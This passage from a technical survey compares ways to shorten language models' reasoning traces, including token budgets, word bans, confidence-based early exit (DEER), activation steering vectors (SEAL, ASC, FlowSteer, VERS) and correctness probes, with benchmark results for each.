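Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar limit, which it calls a thinking budget. When the model reaches it, the software inserts a first-person sentence ending "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now". Qwen3 can then answer from its reasoning so far, without special training to do so.

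Other models need some preparation for tight budgets. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports two problems. The model wrote longer final answers to make up for the missing reasoning, which used up some of the tokens saved. It also often wrote the closing marker a second time, a sign that it was still reasoning after the cut. NVIDIA fixed both problems by training the model on traces truncated to between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and it later trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on truncated traces too. The software also waits up to 500 tokens past the limit for a line break before closing the reasoning, so that the model can finish its sentence.

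This training needs only a small share of the data. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA truncated 3% of the traces at various lengths. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it added 350 training steps on traces the model had generated, with 12% of them truncated at random budgets. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), users can combine such a limit with the model's regular or medium-effort mode.

A token budget sometimes raises accuracy. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports that, for a model that also takes images and video, a reasoning budget of about 13,000 tokens raised the score from 80.3 to 82.8 on MathVista-Mini, a visual mathematics test, and from 67.5 to 70.3 on VideoMME, a video test. NVIDIA suggests that the budget ended some traces that had started repeating. Runs with and without the budget had the same overall maximum of 16,384 tokens, so without it a repeating trace could use them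 all without reaching an answer.

On tasks that need a lot of reasoning, a tight token limit can greatly reduce success. *Sanzaru* (2026) is a benchmark in which teams of models with unequal information must deal with a simulated bomb. Teams using Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 59.7% of episodes with unlimited reasoning, 30.6% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 20.4% with no reasoning. The limit removed about three-quarters of the benefit of reasoning. A developer who chose 4,096 tokens because it worked well on school mathematics would have had no warning of this loss.

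### Asking for brevity and banning words

Muennighoff and colleagues tried the simpler method of telling their model how long its trace could be. The model kept to the stated token limit in only two of five tests, because it could not reliably count its own tokens, even after training to do so. Limiting the number of reasoning steps didn't help much either, because the model wrote longer steps when it had fewer of them and the total length stayed about the same.

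*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested a token-limit prompt on QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. The prompt shortened responses by 3% on AIME and 12% on AMC, an easier math competition.

The NoWait method bans words that tend to open a new round of checking. The list comes from 32 runs of the model QwQ-32B on the 2025 AIME. It includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also ordinary words such as "but", "check" and "now". Before a language model chooses a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. NoWait replaces the scores of the banned words, in all their spellings, with a large negative number, so the model almost never picks them. This is a black-box method because it changes output scores without looking at activations.

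On the 2025 AIME, the ban shortened QwQ-32B's responses by 31% and those of the newer Qwen3-32B by 14%. Accuracy rose by about one point for QwQ-32B and fell by about two for Qwen3-32B. Accuracy differences this small could easily be chance on a 30-question test, even with repeated runs.

The ban doesn't stop the model from checking its work. In one example, Qwen3-32B produced a shorter trace under the ban but still checked its solution in both original equations. Without the ban, it went through essentially the same algebra five times.

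But some models depend on the banned words. The smaller Qwen3 models, which Alibaba produced by distillation, lost more than 5 points on the 2024 AIME and more than 12 on the 2025 AIME under the ban. Wang and colleagues think these models learned to reason by copying the structure of other models' traces, which the ban disrupts. Kimi-VL, a vision model, lost 7 points on its hardest benchmark while its responses became 60% shorter. A developer would therefore have to test the ban on each model, especially on hard questions.

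### Stopping on a confident trial answer

Token limits and word bans apply equally to every question, but how early a model settles on its answer varies widely. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) cut the traces of the 14B R1-Distill model after a fifth of the reasoning steps. The model still correctly answered 61% of the MATH-500 questions that it had solved with full reasoning, but only 35% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond.

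Their method, DEER, decides during the trace whether to stop:

1. The model reasons as usual until it produces "Wait", which usually marks the start of a new stretch of reasoning.
2. The software replaces "Wait" with a request for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
3. The software computes a confidence score $C$ from the probabilities of the trial answer's tokens.
4. If $C$ is above a threshold, usually 0.95, the software closes the reasoning and the model writes its final response. Otherwise, the software deletes the trial answer and the model continues from the "Wait".

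For a trial answer of $n$ tokens, the confidence is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \max_{v}\, p_t(v)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, then $C$ = 0.98 and the model stops.

On four R1-Distill models, DEER shortened responses by 31 to 43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The results for individual benchmarks are noisier. The 14B model lost 5 points on AMC and gained 10 on AIME, but these are differences of two questions out of 40 and three out of 30. Part of the accuracy gain probably comes from getting answers out of traces that would never have finished. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the model kept repeating its verification without DEER and never produced an answer. In a later version covering 11 models and 10 benchmarks, Yang and colleagues (2026)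 report that DEER shortened responses by 19% to 80% on average.

As in the age question, the compute needed for the trial answers depends on whether the software keeps the processed trace in memory. In the 14B model's full traces, "Wait" appeared about every 126 words. DEER stopped at 2,180 words on average, so a typical trace would include about 17 trial answers. If the software keeps the trace in memory, these answers add only about 85 tokens, at five tokens each.

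If the trace has to be sent again for every trial answer, the re-sent text totals about 19,300 words (126 + 252 + … + 2,142). At a fifth of the output price, sending it costs as much as generating 3,860 words, slightly more than the 3,850 words of an average response without DEER. The method would then lose money even though it shortens the trace by 43%. If the operator pays a much lower price for cached text, most of this extra cost disappears.

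A developer can also prompt for trial answers less often. When Yang and colleagues used "Alternatively" instead of "Wait" as the trigger, the number of possible stopping points per trace fell from 34 to 10. This shortened reasoning by 31% instead of 43%, but accuracy was about three points higher, perhaps because each trial answer came after a more complete stretch of reasoning.

Generating trial answers also takes time, but DEER still reduced response time by 43 to 47% on two mathematics benchmarks with a basic serving library. Yang and colleagues later reduced response time further by generating the trial answers in parallel with the ongoing trace. Programming tasks are harder to speed up because the trial answer is a whole program.

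DEER worked less well on some other models. QwQ-32B sometimes kept reasoning after the software had closed the trace, and it made three more errors than with full reasoning. Qwen3 models tend to give high probabilities even to wrong trial answers. The code repository *DEER* (2025) therefore contains a separate version for Qwen3 with two changes.

The first change replaces the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which gives more weight to a single low-probability token. Suppose nine tokens of a ten-token answer have a probability of 1 and the tenth has 0.55. The ordinary average is 0.955, which passes the threshold, but the geometric mean is 0.942, which doesn't. The change helps less with long answers. In a 100-token program with one such token, both averages are above 0.99.

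The second change requires the model to write the closing marker itself after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500 and found that stopping whenever the model wrote the marker gave higher accuracy than stopping on confidence alone. For these models, the marker is the better signal, and it is one they learned in training and that appears in their output.

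*The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) classes DEER as a method based on internal states. But DEER uses only output probabilities, so it is a black-box method by the definition used here. The paper also describes Dynasor-CoT, which doesn't need probabilities. It prompts the model for a trial answer at regular intervals, such as every 64 tokens, and stops the reasoning when several answers in a row agree. In the age question, requiring three matching answers instead of two would have avoided the early stop at 99, but the model would then have had to continue for two more checks after reaching 109.

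### Better reasoning or an earlier stop

Short traces are often more accurate than long ones, but shortening a trace doesn't necessarily improve it. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled answers to AIME questions repeatedly until each trace fit under a limit, and accuracy was higher with tighter limits. They suspect that most short traces are short because the model found the right approach immediately, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking.

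A similar problem affects any comparison between a model's ordinary responses and its shortened ones. A prompt or an effort setting might make the model reason better from the start or just stop sooner. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tried to separate these effects by comparing traces of the same length. They ran each question under two conditions, cut both traces after the same number of tokens, closed the reasoning and checked which answer option the model gave the highest probability. If a trace had already finished, they counted the completed answer. They used all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

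The first experiment used a prompt that asked Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and stated a token limit. The prompt shortened typical traces by 12 to 17%, but changing the limit had little effect. Raising the stated limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens lengthened the median trace on GPQA Diamond only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. A probe could decode the limit from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, but mostly failed once the reasoning had begun. These results fit with the failure of token-limit prompts in *s1*.

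The prompt shortened traces mostly by making them end sooner. When Carlon and colleagues cut traces generated with and without the prompt at the same point, accuracy differed by only −0.5 to +1.3 points on GPQA Diamond and −0.9 to +2.0 points on MMLU-Pro.

Another instruction did better. It gave no number and asked the model to reason concisely and to put an early usable answer first. With a cut at 512 tokens on MMLU-Pro, it had these effects:

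| | Ordinary prompt | Early-answer instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Median length if allowed to finish (tokens) | 1,083 | 679 |
| Finished by token 512 with a correct answer | 18.2% | 31.9% |
| Correct when cut at token 512 | 59.7% | 63.5% |

Much of the improvement came from traces finishing earlier. But in the roughly 60% of pairs where neither trace had finished, the instruction still raised accuracy by 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.0). It therefore seems to have changed the reasoning as well, if only by moving useful steps earlier. At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was only 1.0 point and could have been due to chance.

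The second experiment tested trained effort levels in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Carlon and colleagues let the model finish at low or medium effort, then cut the high-effort trace for the same question at that length. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. However, the comparison favours lower effort because the length of the lower-effort run determines where the high-effort trace is cut.

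A fixed cut at 512 tokens removes this advantage. The largest part of the gap at that cutoff, between 3.4 and 15.8 points, came from questions on which the lower-effort trace had finished and the high-effort trace had not. Pairs in which both were still running contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and accuracy did not clearly differ within any of these groups. Lower effort thus helped mainly by making the model stop sooner, and high effort was sometimes more accurate when it could run to the end.

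The experiment is also a reason to be careful with confidence rules like DEER's. In 21 to 36% of the completed lower-effort traces, the model gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000, compared with 0.2 to 12% of the high-effort traces cut at the same length. A model that stops early can therefore be almost certain of a wrong answer, and raising the confidence threshold would catch few of these errors.

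These results come from two model families and mostly from multiple-choice questions. Carlon and colleagues also note that they did not test prompts and trained effort levels on the same model, so the results can't be used to rank the two. But their design works equally well for methods that change activations. If a steering vector improves the reasoning, its traces should give better answers than ordinary traces cut at the same length. A token limit or a confidence rule may work about as well as the vector if all it does is make the model stop sooner.

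### The baseline for internal methods

Since the outside methods need little or no training, a developer can try all of them before building a probe or a steering vector. The best method depends on the model. A word ban works better on QwQ-32B than on the distilled Qwen3 models, and plain output confidence works better on the R1-Distill models than on Qwen3.

An internal method therefore has to beat the outside method that works best on the same model. For example, an internal method that shortened QwQ-32B's responses on the 2025 AIME by 30% would save no more than banning a list of words does.

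## Steering activations toward shorter reasoning

A steering vector shortens reasoning by changing the model's activations as it generates text. Building one requires access to the weights and a modest number of reasoning traces, but no retraining.

Reported savings from published steering methods range from about 10% to 71%. The baselines vary widely, from a single word penalty for one method to four outside methods for another. In the most detailed comparison with simple alternatives, from November 2026, a steering vector saved more than a one-line prompt, with some loss of accuracy. It saved less than DEER, a rule that stops reasoning when the model is confident in a trial answer.

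### Subtracting two averages

The recipe starts with two sets of activations from the same layer, a set $V$ from verbose reasoning and a set $C$ from concise reasoning. The steering vector is the difference between their averages, and during generation the software adds a multiple of it to the activation $h$:

$$v = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h \in C} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{h \in V} h, \qquad h' = h + \gamma v$$

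This vector is the one described earlier with its sign reversed. It points toward brevity, so the software adds it, and the number $\gamma$ sets the strength.

For example, one coordinate of the activation might have the values 3, 5 and 7 in three verbose passages and 0, 1 and 2 in three concise ones. The averages are 5 and 1, so $v = -4$ in this coordinate, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ an activation of 5 becomes 3. A real vector shifts thousands of coordinates at once. Researchers still have to decide which text counts as verbose, which token's activation to record, and where to add the vector.

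In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took both sets from the same traces. They ran a model on 1,000 training problems from MATH, split each trace at its blank lines and sorted the passages by keyword. Passages that opened with "Wait" or contained phrases like "make sure" counted as reflection. Passages with "Alternatively" or "another approach" counted as changes of approach, and everything else counted as execution. The vector is the average activation for execution minus the average for the other two kinds. The researchers added it only at blank lines, just before a new passage begins.

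Steering in the opposite direction, away from execution, lowered the 7B R1-Distill model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.8% to 65.0%, so the vector affects how the model reasons. A vector built from mathematics also shortened traces on programming problems.

SEAL's best-known result is an 11-point accuracy gain on MATH-500 with 30% fewer tokens, using the 1.5B R1-Distill model. But Chen and colleagues measured it with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and tends to make small reasoning models repeat themselves. With ordinary random sampling, the same model scored 79.9% without steering, compared with 67.0% under greedy decoding. SEAL raised the 79.9% to only 81.6%, so most of the 11-point gain came from offsetting the problems of greedy decoding.

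The only rival method in their tests was a mild form of the word ban, which lowers the scores of words like "wait" without blocking them. With sampling, the savings on MATH-500 were close:

| | R1-Distill 1.5B | R1-Distill 7B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 26% | 19% | 13% |
| Word penalty | 20% | 15% | 14% |

SEAL was also 0.4 to 1.3 points more accurate than the penalty. Chen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for its advantage. When they penalized "wait" and "alternatively", the model wrote more checks in other words, such as "let me double-check". Steering reduced those reworded checks too.

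### Different choices of verbose and concise text

Azizi, Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, compared whole reasoning traces. For each of 50 questions, they paired the model's own reasoning with a terse, mostly mathematical solution that GPT-4o wrote. They ran both through the model, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and averaged the differences to get a steering vector. Their method, ASC, adds this vector at every token. Fewer than 50 pairs may be enough, since *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) reports lengthening and shortening a model's reasoning with a vector from a single pair.

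ASC also has a rule for choosing the strength. It limits how far steering may move the model's output probabilities $p$, as measured by the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') \le \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If $a$ is the rate at which the output scores change as $\gamma$ increases, and that rate is roughly constant, the divergence is at most $\gamma^2 a^2 / 4$. The largest safe strength is then

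$$\gamma = \frac{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{a} \approx \frac{0.063}{a}$$

The full rule adds a correction for curvature. On the 7B R1-Distill model, the rule gave a steering strength close to the point where accuracy began to fall.

Azizi and colleagues used better outside baselines than the SEAL paper did, including DEER and Chain of Draft, a prompt that asks for at most five words per reasoning step. On the 7B model, ASC shortened MATH-500 responses by 61%, Chain of Draft by 54% and DEER by 46%, all with accuracy within about a point of the original. On GSM8K, the reductions were 50% for ASC and 49% for Chain of Draft. The gap on MATH-500 was large only on QwQ-32B, where ASC shortened responses by 51% and the other two by about 25% each.

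The reported speedup of 2.73 times on an 8B model seems too large for a 34% cut in tokens, which would account for about 1.5 times. The token counts and accuracies listed for SEAL on the 7B model exactly match those in SEAL's own paper, so they probably come from there, although the two papers ran the model with different settings. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steer2Edit* that a small subset of a model's components governs many behaviours, so adding one vector to the whole activation can interfere with unrelated features. They also point out that changing activations during generation is awkward in the optimized software that serves models at scale.

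Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, looked for extreme cases. They sampled five responses to each of many mathematics questions. The verbose set contained questions on which all five responses exceeded 16,000 tokens and were full of words like "wait". The concise set contained questions on which all five stayed under 1,000 tokens and had no such words. They scaled the difference $r$ between the two averages to length 1 and removed its direction from every activation, in every layer:

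$$h' = h - \alpha\, r\,(r^\top h)$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this deletes the component of $h$ along $r$, and above 1 it reverses the component's sign. On the 7B R1-Distill model, responses got shorter as $\alpha$ grew, then leveled off, and got longer again beyond 1.5. When asked which power of 4 equals 8, the over-steered model wrote a 1 followed by endless zeros.

Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in $r$. Most of the variance in activations lies in a few directions (ten account for over 70%), so they projected $r$ onto those main directions and discarded the rest. They could steer more strongly with the resulting vector, which cut tokens by up to 71% on mathematics benchmarks with no loss of accuracy.

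The data collection could also add noise. The two sets contain different questions, and those in the verbose set are presumably harder. The verbose activations also come from the end of a response, while the concise ones come from the end of the prompt. The difference between the averages therefore reflects difficulty and position in the text as well as verbosity. SEAL avoids much of this by comparing passages from the same traces.

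### Moving each activation by a different amount

In the one-coordinate example, adding the full vector moves the verbose values 3, 5 and 7 to −1, 1 and 3. Their average now matches that of the concise values 0, 1 and 2, but they are more spread out, and −1 and 3 fall outside the concise range. Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, argue that such misplaced activations make steering less effective. Matching the concise values in the example would require shifting 3, 5 and 7 by −3, −4 and −5 respectively.

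Their method, FlowSteer, learns shifts that depend on the starting point. It pairs a verbose activation $x_0$ with a concise one $x_1$ and draws a straight path between them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad \frac{dx_t}{dt} = x_1 - x_0$$

A small neural network learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$ from the current position $x_t$ and the time $t$. During generation, the software starts at the model's activation and follows the predicted velocity from $t=0$ to $t=1$. A few activation coordinates have very large values. When the network was trained without normalization and a loss that limit their influence, the steered model produced random text and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

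Li and colleagues kept SEAL's layer, training questions and steering points, so the comparison isolates the new kind of shift. Averaged over five mathematics and programming benchmarks, accuracy and tokens per response were:

| | R1-Distill 7B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.5%, 5,327 | 81.4%, 5,446 |
| Chain of Draft prompt | 68.3%, 4,942 | 84.2%, 4,943 |
| SEAL | 73.1%, 4,605 | 82.4%, 5,072 |
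| FlowSteer | 74.5%, 4,181 | 87.1%, 4,922 |

On the 7B model, FlowSteer beats every other method in the table. On QwQ-32B, the prompt is more accurate than SEAL and uses fewer tokens, and FlowSteer uses only 21 fewer tokens than the prompt. FlowSteer also takes longer per answer on QwQ-32B, 190 seconds against 178, because its extra network slows generation.

FlowSteer's accuracy lead over SEAL on QwQ-32B comes almost entirely from five questions on AIME and three on AMC. Li and colleagues ran each benchmark once, with greedy decoding and limits of 10,000 or 15,000 tokens. Under these conditions, reducing looping improves accuracy as well as shortening the output, as it did in SEAL's greedy runs.

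Other researchers vary the steering strength during the trace. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) warns that a fixed push away from overthinking can make the model think too little. *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking* addresses this by tying the vector's strength and direction to the model's confidence. It steers toward brevity when confidence fluctuates, which it treats as a sign of overthinking, and toward more exploration when the model is constantly overconfident, which it treats as a sign of too little thought.

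### VERS against a one-line prompt

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) built a steering vector using a natural language autoencoder and tested the vector against several simple alternatives. A natural language autoencoder is a recent interpretability tool made of two language models. The first describes an activation in English, and the second turns a description back into an activation. Vitenko trained such a pair for Qwen3-1.7B.

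The construction uses one correct trace with 35 points at which the next paragraph opens with a word like "Wait" or "But". At each point, the first model writes a description $e_i$, whose last paragraph predicts what text will follow. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with a fixed one predicting that the solution simply continues, which gives an edited description $e_i'$. If $R$ is the second model, the steering vector $N$ is the average of the changes, scaled to length 1:

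$$\delta_i = R(e_i') - R(e_i), \qquad N \propto \sum_{i=1}^{35} \frac{\delta_i}{\|\delta_i\|}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha \|h\| N$$

The software adds $N$ at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. At full strength, $\alpha = 1$, the added vector has the same norm as the activation. Random vectors of that norm did not shorten responses, which suggests that $N$ does not shorten them just by damaging the model.

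The simplest competitor was an addition to the system prompt: "Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations." Vitenko sampled four answers to each question and found the following savings and changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Questions | VERS: tokens saved | VERS: accuracy | Prompt: tokens saved | Prompt: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of GSM8K (1,319) | 45.8% | −0.82 | 34.9% | −0.09 |
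| Harder part of GSM8K (322) | 51.0% | −0.16 | 32.1% | +2.64 |
| MATH-500 | 31.3% | −3.05 | 23.9% | −1.75 |

VERS shortens reasoning by 11 points more than the prompt on GSM8K and 7 points more on MATH-500. It also loses more accuracy, so neither difference measures what steering adds over prompting at equal accuracy. On the 322 harder questions, which the unsteered model solves 63% of the time, the prompt makes reasoning shorter and more accurate, and VERS is 2.8 points less accurate than the prompt.

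VERS and the prompt can be roughly compared at equal accuracy on MATH. On 400 MATH questions outside MATH-500 with the same mix of difficulty, VERS at half strength saved 29.8% and lost 1.62 points of accuracy. The prompt lost about as much accuracy on MATH-500, but its saving was some 6 percentage points smaller. This comparison combines two question sets, and each accuracy figure is uncertain by more than a point, so the true advantage of VERS could be somewhat smaller or larger.

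Vitenko also built an ordinary steering vector for the same model by subtracting average activations before "Wait" paragraphs from those before ordinary paragraphs in 297 traces. It saved less than adding one line to the prompt did, with savings of 20.1% against 23.9% on MATH-500 and 26.8% against 37.0% on the GSM8K questions the model reliably solves. It lost slightly less accuracy, but overall it offered little that the prompt did not.

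The autoencoder seems to have produced a better vector than subtraction did. In an earlier test, both vectors removed about 90% of the paragraphs that opened with a doubt, but VERS shortened the median trace by 55% and the ordinary vector by 27%. Whether reading the model's activations was essential is less clear, because Vitenko did not test whether the second model would have produced an equally good vector from handwritten descriptions of checking and continuing.

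### VERS against SEAL, DEER and a word ban

Vitenko used the same 400 MATH questions to compare VERS with three published methods, SEAL, DEER and a word ban, all on Qwen3-1.7B. Vitenko tuned SEAL's strength for this model and counted DEER's trial answers as part of its computation. The comparison included two versions of the word ban, one applied everywhere and one applied only at the paragraph breaks where VERS steers.

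| Method | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.94 |
| VERS, full strength | 32.2% | −3.12 |
| Word ban everywhere | 30.5% | −5.06 |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | −1.62 |
| Word ban at VERS's steering points | 24.8% | −2.62 |
| SEAL, tuned | 18.6% | −1.75 |

DEER and full-strength VERS lose nearly the same accuracy, so the difference between them almost directly measures the counterfactual increment. That difference is −5.4 points, with a 95% interval from −10.3 to −0.8. On this model and these questions, the best black-box method beat the best steering vector.

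DEER's lead is 300 tokens per question, which re-sending the trace for trial answers could easily use up. But anyone who can add vectors to activations controls the serving software and can normally keep the trace in memory, so most people who can use VERS can also run DEER with little overhead. Trial answers also cause a delay, which Vitenko did not measure and which could still favour steering.

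Steering does better against the word ban. Half-strength VERS and the restricted ban act at the same places in the trace, but VERS saved 5 points more. Its accuracy was also about 1 point higher, though that difference could be due to chance. In one example, the ban led the model to continue its checks in Chinese. Half-strength VERS also saved 11 points more than tuned SEAL at about the same accuracy.

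A common scale helps compare methods when one saves more tokens and another loses less accuracy. Vitenko calculated the tokens used per solved question by a system that checks every answer against the known solution, tries the shortened method twice and then falls back on two ordinary attempts. DEER, half-strength VERS and SEAL each solved 96% of the questions this way. DEER used 9,083 tokens per solved question, VERS 9,688, SEAL 11,084 and the unmodified model 13,084. Few applications have known solutions to check against, but the ranking agrees with the direct comparison.

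### Reasoning after a settled answer

DEER stops the model, while VERS lets it go on more briefly. To find out what the remaining reasoning is worth, Vitenko let Qwen3-1.7B work on 387 questions, nearly all from GSM8K, until four successive trial answers agreed. This typically took about 540 tokens. From exactly the same text, the model then continued in different ways:

| After the answer settled | Further reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
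|---|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 0 | 39.5% |
| Close the reasoning and write an answer | 0 | 49.4% |
| Continue normally | 2,388 | 53.2% |
| Continue with VERS | 588 | 53.0% |

Returning the settled answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, so the later reasoning often corrected an answer that had looked final. Closing the reasoning lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points, presumably because the model could still correct itself while writing out its solution. With VERS, the model wrote 75% less after the settling point and kept nearly all of the benefit of the later reasoning, although the 95% interval for the accuracy change runs from −3.2 to +2.7 points.

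Vitenko chose these questions to cover all levels of difficulty for the model, so the model gets almost half of them wrong even when it reasons to the end. On easier questions, fewer settled answers would need correcting. The settings for VERS also came from nearly the same questions, which may make its result slightly too favourable.

Even so, the experiment is the best evidence that steering can save tokens that stopping cannot. A stopping rule either keeps all of the later reasoning or cuts all of it, and agreement among trial answers is not enough to show when cutting is safe. A developer could instead steer from the point where the answer settles, because most of the text after that is confirmation but some of it still matters.

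### Larger models and harder problems

Training the autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so Vitenko reused the small model's vector on larger ones. The method runs the same text through both models, records about 46,700 pairs of activations and fits a linear map from the small model's activations to the large one's. Applying the map to $N$ gives a vector for the large model, and only its strength has to be tuned again.

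On the 400 MATH questions, the mapped vector shortened responses by 31.9% on Qwen3-8B, 30.2% on the 30B model and 35.1% on the 235B model, with accuracy losses below one point. Random vectors sent through the same maps lengthened responses. The steering effect therefore isn't limited to very small models. But these models already solve 98 to 99% of the questions, and the 235B model was tested only against a random vector, so the result doesn't show whether a prompt or DEER would have shortened its responses as much.

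On 128 competition problems, VERS lost accuracy at every size:

| Model size | Accuracy without steering | Change with VERS (points) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.0% | −7.0 | 14.1% |
| 8B | 72.7% | −3.2 | 11.1% |
| 30B | 76.6% | −5.4 | 11.6% |
| 235B | 83.4% | −5.6 | 22.5% |

The 1.7B model still lost 5.6 points at half strength. At full strength, it also switched into Chinese in 37% of its responses. Outside methods lost points on these problems too. DEER saved about 8% on each model but lost 2.2 points on the 1.7B and 2.7 on the 8B. On the 8B model, the restricted word ban did slightly better than VERS in both respects, saving 13.1% and losing 2.6 points.

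MATH-500 shows the same pattern within a single benchmark. VERS did not reduce accuracy on the easiest of the five difficulty levels, but it reduced accuracy by 2.0 points on the fourth and 8.2 on the fifth. This is probably because more of the checks are useful on hard problems, and a fixed vector discourages both useful and useless checks.

Vitenko tried to make the steering more selective by comparing trial answers before and after 43,539 episodes of doubt. Of these episodes, 1.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 41% left a right answer unchanged. In most of the others, the answer was wrong both before and after. A vector built only from the redundant episodes was almost identical to one built from the useful episodes (cosine 0.98 to 0.99), and it reduced accuracy as much as $N$ did.

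The second attempt used a probe to predict when a useful check was about to start, and switched the steering off there. The probe ranked a random useful point above a random other point 84% of the time, but useful checks follow only about 0.5% of paragraph breaks. When the probe was set to switch the steering off at 10% of the breaks, it caught 37% of the useful ones, so only about one switch in fifty was correct. On 400 hard MATH questions, steering with the probe saved 20.1% of tokens, while switching the steering off at random at the same share of breaks saved 29.5% and was no less accurate. The activations contain information about which checks matter, but this probe could not extract enough of it to be useful.

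### Steering a model already trained to be brief

All these comparisons test steering and its competitors separately. An AI developer that already trains its models with a length penalty would need to know how many more tokens it could save at the same accuracy by adding a steering vector to such a model. Vitenko included models fine-tuned to write shorter traces but ran them only without steering.

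Li and colleagues did not compare steering with models trained for brevity, but suggested that steering could be applied to those models too. Huang and colleagues also excluded training-based methods because they considered these orthogonal to their own. A developer can combine steering with training, but the total savings may be less than the sum of each method's savings, because steering mostly removes repeated checks, and Moonshot's training method Toggle already made those much less common.

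The published savings offer only indirect hints. In Chen and colleagues' sampled runs, SEAL saved 26% and 19% on the two R1-Distill models, which were not trained with reinforcement learning, and 13% on QwQ-32B, which was. FlowSteer's savings shrank in the same order. But ASC reported a 51% saving on QwQ-32B, and Vitenko's vector saved 35% on Qwen3-235B, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning evidently leaves plenty of text for steering to remove, but a length penalty targets that text directly.

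## Stopping early by reading the model's internal state

A probe used for early exit only decides when a model stops writing, whereas a steering vector changes what it writes. The probe doesn't need the trial answers that rules like DEER require at every check. This helps only if the activations reliably indicate whether the answer has settled. Dong and colleagues compared a simple probe with black-box stopping rules on two tasks, and the best black-box rule saved 11 to 12 percentage points more than the probe.

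### Training a probe to recognise correct answers

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on five R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B. They split each trace into passages at words like "wait" and "alternatively", then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find any answer in each passage and check whether it was correct. They merged passages without an answer into a neighbouring one, so every passage had one answer and one label $y$, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Each probe's input was the last layer's activation at the passage's final token.

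Most intermediate answers are correct, so a probe could score well by calling everything correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore weighted the two kinds of error differently in the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,w\,\alpha\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]$$

$p_i$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that answer $i$ is correct, $w$ is the ratio of wrong to correct answers, and $\alpha$ is a tuned constant. On MATH, 77% of the intermediate answers from the 8B R1-Distill model were correct, so $w = 0.23/0.77 \approx 0.3$. With $\alpha = 1$, each correct answer counts about three-tenths as much as a wrong one, so the two groups have equal total weight.

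On MATH, the probe ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 84% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Its probabilities were also well calibrated, differing from the actual share of correct answers by an average of only three percentage points. Good calibration makes it easier to choose the threshold at which the software stops and returns the latest answer. In the age question, software using a good probe would continue past 99, 112 and 119 and stop at the first 109.

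With a threshold of 0.85, the rule saved about 24% of the tokens on MATH, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 0.9, it saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. These figures come from truncating traces that the model had already finished. In live use, the software would also have to identify which passages contain an answer, which Gemini did in the experiment.

This test compared the probe with only one other rule, which stopped the model after a fixed number of intermediate answers. At about the same token use, that rule scored 82.5% and the probe scored 87.4%, so the probe's signal is clearly informative. But counting answers is a crude way to decide when to stop, since one question may need a single attempt and another five. Zhang and colleagues did not test a token budget or a rule based on the model's confidence in a trial answer, either of which might have matched the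 probe.

Tan and colleagues did compare this kind of probe with output confidence, though on a harder decision. The rules had to choose before any reasoning whether the model should reason at all. On the 7B R1-Distill model, they saved the following shares of tokens, with accuracy within one point of full reasoning in every case:

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 17.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
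| DEER's confidence score | 12.5% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| Entropy of the trial answer | 10.8% | 5.6% | 20.8% |

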